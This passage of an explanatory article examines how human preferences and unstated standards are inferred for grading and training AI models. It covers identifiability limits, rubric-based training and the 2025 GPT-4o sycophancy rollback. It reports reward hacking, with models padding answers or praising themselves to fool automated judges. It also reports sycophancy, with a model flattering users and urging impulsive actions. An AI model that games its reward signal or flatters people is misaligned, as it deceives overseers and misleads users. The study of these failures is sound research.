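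The proof assumes that people who see a tie are equally likely to pick either side, and that their second choice is independent of their first. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which would exaggerate lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for every pair. Most real datasets have one or a few labels per pair, so an analyst would have to combine many pairs and could estimate only an average across them.

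Asking people to judge the same pair more than once also gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 0.46 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so A wins 61% of the time. A also wins 61% of the time if three-quarters of people prefer A by 1.5 and the rest prefer B by 8, although B's average utility is then higher by 0.875. One label per person cannot distinguish these two populations, but two labels per person can, because each person's choices would match 53% of the time in the first population and 78% in the second.

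Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats are enough to rank AI models by average utility. One of their methods shows each person the same two models' outputs d times for a task and counts the first model's wins, W. It then estimates the difference in utility as:

estimate = (H(W) − H(d − W)) / β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

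If the first model wins three times out of four and β is 1, the estimate is 1.83 − 1 = 0.83. The true difference is the sum of an infinite series, and the estimate equals, on average, the sum of the first d terms. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats only has to grow in proportion to log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method that works for every population can improve on this logarithmic growth. A simpler method, which caps each estimate at the largest possible difference and then averages, needs the number of repeats to grow at least in proportion to 1/gap².

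These results assume that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same known β, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that repeated choices are independent. Even then, this method can require many repeats when people are consistent, because someone who nearly always picks A reveals which answer she prefers but very little about how much she prefers it. Halving the gap takes about two more repeats per person and task when β = 1, but about 100 more when β = 5.

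Pairwise comparisons also don't show which outputs appeal to the same people. Suppose answers A, B and C each win half their comparisons. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each answer will be the favourite of a third of people. If A and B are so similar that anyone who likes one likes the other, C will be the favourite of about half and A and B of about a quarter each. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that pairwise choices cannot reveal such correlations, but that choices of the best of three can if utilities follow a joint normal distribution. Even then, the choices don't determine the zero or unit of the utilities.

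### When no set of scores fits

People's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of each comparison, training gives all three answers the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training always finds the closest fit the formula allows, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore change when developers collect a different mix of pairs.

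They also show that the formula holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are generated independently. They warn that it may not hold when someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one. The warning applies mainly to datasets that label the edited version as better by design. If people choose between the two versions, and their choices follow the formula, it does not matter how the pair was made.

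A weighted sum can also be the wrong way to combine criteria. Suppose a maintainer gives a patch a grade of 1 if it has both good tests and clear code, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. She grades 50 patches with both, 10 with only good tests and 40 with only clear code. The weighted sum that fits her grades best gives tests a weight of 0.69 and clarity 0.17. Clarity seems less important only because more of the patches that got a 0 had clear code than had good tests. *Learning What Evaluators Value* proves that unbalanced samples can make the less important criterion look like the more important one.

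More patches in the same proportions would not correct these weights, but a more flexible model would. The paper's own method does not assume a weighted sum, and its error falls to zero as the data grow if the noise is independent and normally distributed and every combination of criterion scores has some chance of appearing. The last condition fails when the scores on some criteria always rise and fall together.

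The guarantee also weakens quickly as criteria are added. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the bound on the error takes eight times as much data with three criteria and 64 times as much with six. On hotel reviews with six criteria, the method reduced the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, but the improvement was small next to the noise in people's ratings.

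### Mistakes and values

The DSArena user who chose better charts over better statistics may have cared more about charts, or may have missed the flaw in the analysis. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the confident answer then scores 0.85 higher. The raters may value its confidence that much more than the other answer's correctness. Or they may value correctness more, by 1, and have a bias of 1.85 towards anything that sounds confident. Their choices depend only on the sum of the value and the bias. Researchers can't separate these two by finding pairs in which they differ, as they can with tests and clarity, because both are responses to the same confident wording.

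Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Watching her in more situations does not help identify her reward, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

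Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and behaves as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
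- She wants to do anything except what she does at each moment, and always fails.

Each program needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to contain enough information to work out her behaviour and also specify what she wants and how each bias affects her. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

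Choosing the simplest explanation of a rater's behaviour cannot even determine whether she wants something or its opposite. Suppose one explanation is that she wants correct answers and usually recognises them. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a rater who wants wrong answers and is usually mistaken about which ones are wrong. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the program for the second is hardly any longer.

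The argument about reversal is hard to refute, but the claim that sensible explanations are longer is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture with supporting arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short, but they would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

### Assuming something about mistakes

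People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few weak ones, combined with data, will be enough to infer people's values.

The Bradley-Terry formula already makes the strong assumption that people choose the option they value more at least half the time. This rules out a rater who wants wrong answers but usually picks correct ones by mistake. But anyone using the formula must also treat every systematic bias as a value, so in the example above they would conclude that raters value confidence over correctness.

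Economists have studied weaker assumptions, some of them about attention. A rater may choose A more often than B only because she often fails to read B. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) shows that her choices can still reveal her preference if there is a limit on how often she overlooks B. Suppose she overlooks B in at most a third of cases and otherwise picks the answer she prefers. If she preferred B, she would pick A at most a third of the time, so if she picks A two-thirds of the time, she must prefer A. If she might overlook B in 70% of cases, the same choices would not show which she prefers.

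An analyst who cannot justify a precise assumption can report every preference that fits the data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes this approach and notes that mild assumptions about attention can greatly shorten the list. Other models need different data. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), for example, assumes that a person's choices follow its model of fast and slow thinking, and recovers her preferences from how her relative chances of choosing two options change when a third becomes available.

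*Preference Identification* (2018) shows that enough choices between pairs of options can reveal one person's order of preference as precisely as an analyst likes, if that order respects some ordering known in advance, such as that more money is better than less. The result is weaker for utilities, because many different sets of numbers can represent the same order.

### Which additional data would help?

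Different kinds of data remove different limits:

| Addition | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which criteria conflict | The weight of each criterion relative to the others | Whether a weight reflects a value or a bias |
| Rater identities, with several labels each | Whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people | Whose preferences are stronger, unless everyone is equally noisy |
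| Scores on each criterion | Whether a rater missed a flaw or gave it little weight | The weights of criteria whose scores always move together |
| A verdict such as "good enough to merge" | Where acceptable quality begins on the scale | The size of a unit on the scale |
| Stated reasons | Which explanations to test first | Whether the reasons are true |

Pairs designed to separate criteria are probably the most useful for the effort. In the tests and clarity example, the recorded pairs show that the weights add up to 4. If the maintainer then judges 100 pairs with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 and picks the better-tested patch in 88, the difference between the weights is about 2, with a margin of error of 0.6, so the weights are about 3 and 1. The patches in each new pair must not differ in any other way that matters to her, which is hard to guarantee when nobody has a full list of her criteria.

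Rater identities let researchers fit separate weights for each person or group, then combine them by an explicit rule instead of an accidental Borda count. Even two labels from the same person help researchers estimate how much people differ. But the data may not record the rater characteristics that matter. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *DPO with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that cultural, political and geographical influences on preferences are hard to anticipate. They propose an algorithm that looks for groups of raters in the data instead of defining them beforehand.

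*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that if every type of rater labels every pair, a model can learn average utility from the unanimous cases alone. For example, if three raters prefer A by 1.5 and a fourth prefers B by 8, the average favours B. All four agree in only 0.6% of cases, but when they do, they choose B 97% of the time. The paper proves that, with more than three types, any method of this kind that is guaranteed to find the right answer must discard every pair on which raters disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids discarding those pairs.

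Neither approach solves the problem of scale. The fourth rater may have a very strong preference, or an ordinary preference and very consistent judgement. Averaging utilities treats the 8 as strength of preference, which is right only if all four raters' judgements are equally noisy.

Scores on each criterion would have helped explain why the DSArena user chose the flawed report. Equal scores for correctness would suggest that he missed the flaw, while a lower score for the flawed report would mean that he gave correctness less weight than other criteria. This works only if raters don't adjust their scores to match their overall choice.

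Criterion scores can also provide evidence that the list of criteria is incomplete. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, score papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, then give an overall rating. *Learning What Evaluators Value* estimates that nearly 16% of 2026 decisions would change if every reviewer combined the three scores the same way. The paper treats departures from the common pattern as bias, but some reviewers may have been responding to a fourth quality the form did not ask about. If several reviewers of the same paper depart from the pattern in the same direction, an unstated standard is a more likely explanation than individual bias.

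Stated reasons can help separate mistakes from values, but only if we assume that people's explanations are at least roughly accurate. Explanations are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to them. A more direct test is to point out the statistical flaw to the DSArena user and ask him to choose again. If he switches, the first choice was probably a mistake. This conclusion still relies on the normative assumption that people's informed choices are a better guide to what they value than their uninformed ones.

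## Can learned standards be trusted to guide grading and training?

A criterion that explains people's past choices can still be a bad guide to grading or training. Suppose an analyst has concluded that people want cleaning instructions in order and would like to add this to the rubric. The criterion should first pass three tests:

1. It predicts the choices of held-out raters.
2. It holds on new tasks and on outputs from new models. People who want ordered steps for removing a stain may not want them in advice about a bereavement.
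3. It survives being optimised against. When a developer trains a model to meet the criterion, people should still find that the answers have improved. A model that learned to number every sentence would meet it without helping anyone.

A standard that passes only the first two can still help grade finished outputs, as long as nobody trains a model on the grades.

### Predicting other people's choices

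A high agreement rate means little if it comes from the same cases researchers used to write the rubric. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built an AI facilitator for three-person text discussions. The facilitator decides at each turn whether to speak and what to say, following written rules that a language model keeps revising. An automated judge compares what the facilitator would do under the old and new rules, and its verdicts guide the next revision.

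With its first rubric, the judge reached a kappa of only 0.29 with human annotators. It also led the facilitator to adopt a bad rule that no annotator had endorsed, which was to step in after a fixed number of turns. Liu and colleagues then studied where the judge and the annotators agreed and disagreed, and concluded that people first considered how the conversation was going. A remark that helps a stalled group may interrupt a productive one. The revised rubric therefore makes the judge classify the conversation as one of six states, such as productive, confused or stalled, before it looks at the two options. It also limits the score for remarks with certain faults, such as misdescribing the discussion. With these revisions, kappa rose to 0.70.

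This looks like a real unstated standard, but Liu and colleagues describe only one set of 50 moments, each with votes from four annotators, and they report the revised judge's 0.70 on that same set rather than on new cases. The new rubric may therefore fit quirks of that set. With only 50 moments, the raw agreement of 80% also has a margin of error of about 11 points. More encouragingly, the judge was right whenever at least three of the four annotators agreed, and all ten of its misses were on moments that split the annotators evenly.

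Findeis and colleagues tested their extracted principles on new pairs, but only from the same dataset. Predicting the preferences of new people is a harder test, because a principle can predict new pairs well by capturing the tastes of a few raters who supplied many of the ratings. TASTE checked its labels against held-out researchers after a discussion stage, which shows that testing on new people is feasible.

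Another approach is to learn each person's standard separately instead of a shared one. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot answers on helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing A, B or neutral. The annotators then watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. A language model predicts a person's next judgement from up to eight of their earlier ones, with or without the explanations.

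The method raised accuracy by an average of only 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. In the best of 64 settings, eight examples with explanations raised accuracy on harmlessness from 48.2% to 58.1%. A person's own examples worked better than other people's, so the method did learn something personal. But it did not significantly beat always guessing the person's most frequent answer. When someone disagreed with the majority, it predicted their answer about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

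The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. He and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to judge the same items again later, so nobody knows how predictable these people's judgements were.

### New tasks and new models

Several preferences have already failed to carry over from one dataset to another, including those for flippant jokes and long scientific answers.

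Weights also differ between tasks on a single website. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, had GPT-4-Turbo rate chatbot answers on 29 properties and fitted separate weights for each type of request. The property that most helped an answer win was rich information when users asked for advice, length in casual conversation and novelty in creative writing. Pooling these requests would produce average weights that might suit none of them.

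The PersonaJudge results are similar. Ten people judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the method's success at predicting a person on one task was only weakly related to its success on the other (r = 0.18). How often each person answered "neutral" was more consistent across the two tasks (r = 0.73). Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but a person's tendency to be even-handed may be more stable than their view of what makes an answer good.

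New models cause a different problem, because they make mistakes that nobody had in mind when writing the rubric. One earlier training run produced a model that praised its own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge often believed it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe this case and propose a method, OnlineRubrics, that adds criteria while a model is training. At each step, for each prompt:

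1. The current model and an earlier version of it each write eight answers.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria with weights and merges any duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and the model learns from the scores.

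In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as one that doesn't. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion that penalizes padding.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to look for missing criteria. They assume that an answer's true value is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. Training nudges the model in whatever direction raises its score, and they prove a limit on how far that direction can be from the right one:

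error in direction ≤ S × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

The w's are the weights of the m missing criteria, and S measures how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in training. If the rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 3 and 1, the limit is 4S. Adding the criterion with weight 3 lowers the limit to S. But the proof assumes that the judge applies the criteria correctly and that the weights in the rubric are right. A new criterion that people do not hold could make training worse.

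The experiments do not establish whether people hold the new criteria. Automated judges did all the grading on the open-ended tasks. A small model trained with OnlineRubrics had a win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat answers, compared with 46.4% when trained on human-written rubrics alone. Correcting for answer length reduced the difference from 8.6 points to 2.4. On GPQA-Diamond, which has science questions with known answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

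*MetaRubric* (2026) is more cautious about new criteria. It revises and reweights the rubric in response to the model's errors, but preserves what the original criteria were meant to require. It also tests the judge by deleting the part of an answer that earned a point, and finds that the judge sometimes awards the point anyway.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A learned standard is a measure of what people want, so the law applies once a developer uses it to choose or train a model.

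Choosing among answers is the milder case. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Across ordinary answers, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71. On average, the highest-scoring answer out of 100 will score about 3.5 above the mean. Half of that is error, but the answer is still much better than a typical one.

Training can do more damage than grading because it changes the answers. A criterion that rewards numbered steps may work well on existing answers because careful writers tend to number their steps. But a model trained on that criterion can learn to add the numbers without the care, and numbering then no longer indicates a careful answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking as this kind of failure, in which the score on an imperfect measure rises while the result on the real objective gets worse.

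In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed the pattern in reward models. As they trained a model harder against a reward model, its score on a more trustworthy measure rose and then fell. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

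The two scores rose together at first. At about step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A judge that was always too harsh or too generous would shift its whole curve up or down, so fixed biases cannot explain why the curves diverged. Errors that changed with the model's style could explain it. The stronger judge is also not a person, so its scores may not match human judgements.

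Yang and colleagues' remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns points every time. Late in training, this raised the average score given by the stronger judge from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Scores still declined, but more slowly. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak of 67.5% would have worked better, but finding that peak requires a better judge than the one used in training. The researchers didn't train with the stronger judge because it cost about 20 times as much.

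### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Training can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out a standard, and a better judge would fix only the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two failures by checking training judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

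The training judge's errors were measured as the share of criteria it marked as newly met by the model on which all three panel members disagreed with it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% over a medical training run. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were giving full credit for meeting half of a criterion and crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

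They then had the panel compare answers from the model trained with the stronger judge to answers from the original, untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 2.91 lower on conciseness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 0.85 lower on factual correctness.

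The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid. Rubric writers, human or automated, can list what a good answer mentions, but they can't list every way to be long-winded or subtly wrong. So the trained model kept adding material. Conciseness is a good example of a standard that hardly matters until a model is trained to score well on a rubric that omits it.

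No people compared the answers, so this is not direct evidence about human standards. But without a rubric, the automated judges still preferred the shorter answers, even though such judges often favour longer ones, a bias that should have helped the trained model. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once and describe the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline as a correlation.

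They also propose a cheaper warning sign. A developer can have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely the model is to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning to meet the rubric. The measure closely tracked the panel's rubric scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and levelled off or reversed in the runs with the weak judge. With the stronger judge it kept rising to the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. The measure can therefore detect when the model is fooling the judge, but not when the rubric is incomplete.

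The facilitation study provides rarer evidence because it tested the optimised facilitator with people. On recorded conversations, the judge with the revised rubric preferred the learned facilitator to the expert-written ones, with a win rate of 61.4%. Liu and colleagues then tried the learned facilitator with 154 new groups. Participants reported less friction than earlier groups had with the expert-written facilitators (1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale), and the facilitator took 25% fewer turns.

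However, the new groups rated the facilitator's productivity 0.30 points lower. They had also expected less of an AI facilitator, and after Liu and colleagues subtracted each person's expectations, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. The revised rubric at least seems to have avoided the first one's faults. Its judge scored each moment separately, so it could score silence well every time without accounting for the effect of a long silence on a group.

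### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after a few days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data,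 so the thumbs ratings may not be the only cause.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because the other results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

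All three tests apply here. The thumbs ratings passed a version of the held-out test, because they predicted what other users would like in the short term, but they failed once OpenAI optimised against them. The testers seem to have been applying a standard that they could not yet state. OpenAI had already written that standard down in its published guidelines for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, but no launch test measured it.

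The case is weaker evidence for trusting testers' instincts in general, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If this is common, stopping a launch whenever testers have such doubts would block many good updates.

### Which standards deserve to be learned?

The thumbs ratings also raise the question of whether a judge should reward agreement. People like agreement, so a judge that learned to reward it would predict their choices better. But better prediction alone doesn't justify building such a judge, and no reliability test can settle whether anyone should.

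Researchers found two such preferences early on. In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers marked factual errors in answers that language models had written in either an assertive or a cautious tone. The researchers carefully checked some of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported an error rate 22 points lower than the researchers' for assertive answers, but only 5 points lower for cautious ones. In the chatbot votes that Li and colleagues analysed, when users had expressed an opinion, supporting that opinion helped an answer more than any other property. Admitting limits was among the properties that hurt an answer most.

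Those results concern models from 2023, but people still reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

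Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. When a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. In policy discussions and writing tasks, people rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three.

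This doesn't quite show that people dislike accuracy, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the accurate version also disagreed more, so people may have been reacting to its manner. The sycophantic versions got no higher ratings than the ordinary one. Still, what people reward can clearly differ from what they ask for. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness from AI more often than for any other value.

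One response is to follow the rewards and aim for people's revealed preferences, the ones their choices show. Economists have used this approach since Paul Samuelson introduced it in the 1930s, and there are good reasons to apply it to raters. People's accounts of their own standards are often wrong, as the stockings experiment suggested. A survey respondent can ask for truthfulness without consequence, while a person who picks an answer has to live with it. And if a developer overrules the choices, the developer's standards replace the users'. Movva and colleagues did this when they relabelled LMArena votes about unsafe requests, though few people would object in that case.

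The rival view is that a judge should learn only the standards that people would endorse if they knew how those standards affected their judgements. The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar distinction between the preferences people show and those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Someone who learns that a confident tone made her miss a factual error will probably not want a judge to copy her. Supporters can also reply that relying on revealed preferences is not neutral, because a developer who goes only by people's choices has decided to treat every bias as a value.

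Defenders of revealed preferences have a strong answer to Harsanyi. Robert Sugden and other economists doubt that everyone has a consistent set of true preferences underneath their biases. If people construct preferences on the spot, as Slovic argued, then careful reflection is another situation in which they construct them, and a developer who claims to know what people would prefer on reflection may be guessing. People may also endorse preferences because they sound noble. For example, someone might sincerely reject their own liking for jokes, then find a humourless assistant tiresome.

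The endorsed view doesn't have to rely on an imaginary ideal person, because a researcher can show real raters how a cue affected their choices and ask whether they stand by those choices. Unstated standards make this harder, because people may be unable to endorse a rule they can't put into words. For example, a reviewer may reliably recognise originality but reject every definition of it. She can still look at a batch of the automated judge's verdicts and say whether she would have been happy to make them.

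The case for using the standards people would endorse on reflection, rather than the ones their choices reveal, is strongest where people fail at something they were trying to do. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were told to find factual errors, and a confident tone made them miss some. This was a mistake rather than a taste for confidence, so we don't need to imagine the workers' ideal selves to conclude that a judge should not learn it. A preference for responses that agree with the user is less clear-cut, since a person who describes a painful quarrel may knowingly want comfort. In matters of taste, such as whether to use lists or paragraphs, there is seldom a mistake to correct, and people's choices are probably the best guide available.

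### What to do when a standard fails

The right fallback depends on why the standard failed. If held-out raters don't share it, it may be one person's taste, and the simplest solution is to drop it. If it fails on new tasks, a developer can restrict it to the tasks where it works. The problem is harder when people share a standard but no written criterion captures it well enough.

| Option | Most useful when | Main costs |
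|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model directly on preferences | People agree but cannot say why | Thousands of labels, new ones as outputs change, and scores that nobody can easily inspect |
| Have experts discuss cases | Experts overlook different things | Expert time, about ten minutes per proposal in TASTE, and the risk that a persuasive person sways the rest |
| Send uncertain cases to people | The judge knows when it may be wrong | A human label for every such case, and delay |
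| Leave the judgement to people | Errors are serious and few cases need a decision | A dollar or more per label, far more for experts, and people's own biases |

A reward model avoids what is lost when people put a standard into words. But it also learns their liking for agreement and assertive answers, and it has no list of criteria from which to remove these preferences. Gao and colleagues' results mean that it is no safer to optimise against than a written standard. It therefore suits a standard that people share and endorse but can't express, and is a poor way to fix one that failed when used in training.

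Learning individual people's standards has similar drawbacks. The spoken explanations that helped PersonaJudge most took roughly five times as long to collect as an automatic log of people's clicks. The log took little effort to collect, but adding it often made the predictions worse.

Sending only the uncertain cases to people can save a lot of money. Suppose a judge is confident about 700 of 1,000 pairs and matches people's preferences on 90% of those, but on only 60% of the other 300. By itself, it gets 810 right. If people label the 300 instead and match the shared preference 80% of the time, the total rises to 870. At Lambert's estimated prices, those 300 labels would cost at least $300, compared with at least $1,000 for having people label all 1,000 pairs.

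The saving depends on the judge having low confidence in the verdicts it gets wrong. Its confidence may drop when two criteria it uses conflict, but not because it lacks a criterion. The automated panel that nearly always preferred the same model's stories would have sent very few of them to people. So a developer who uses this method should also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts. Fifty extra labels would cost about $50 and would probably reveal a missing criterion if it affected many verdicts, but not if it affected only a few.

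Some uncertain cases will have no agreed human answer. All the facilitation judge's misses were on moments that split the annotators two against two. One more person would break the tie, but a different person might well have broken it the other way. A developer could instead record a tie and leave the case out of training.

People cannot judge every answer a model writes during training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt over hundreds of steps. But people can grade a sample at intervals and stop the run when quality falls, as the stronger judge did in that experiment. They should judge each answer as a whole, without the training rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel noticed the decline in quality only when it wasn't using one.

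People can also keep the final decision about a release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user tests look good. This will sometimes delay a model with nothing wrong with it. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, which would give testers more time to work out what is bothering them and a chance to turn a vague complaint into a test for the next model.
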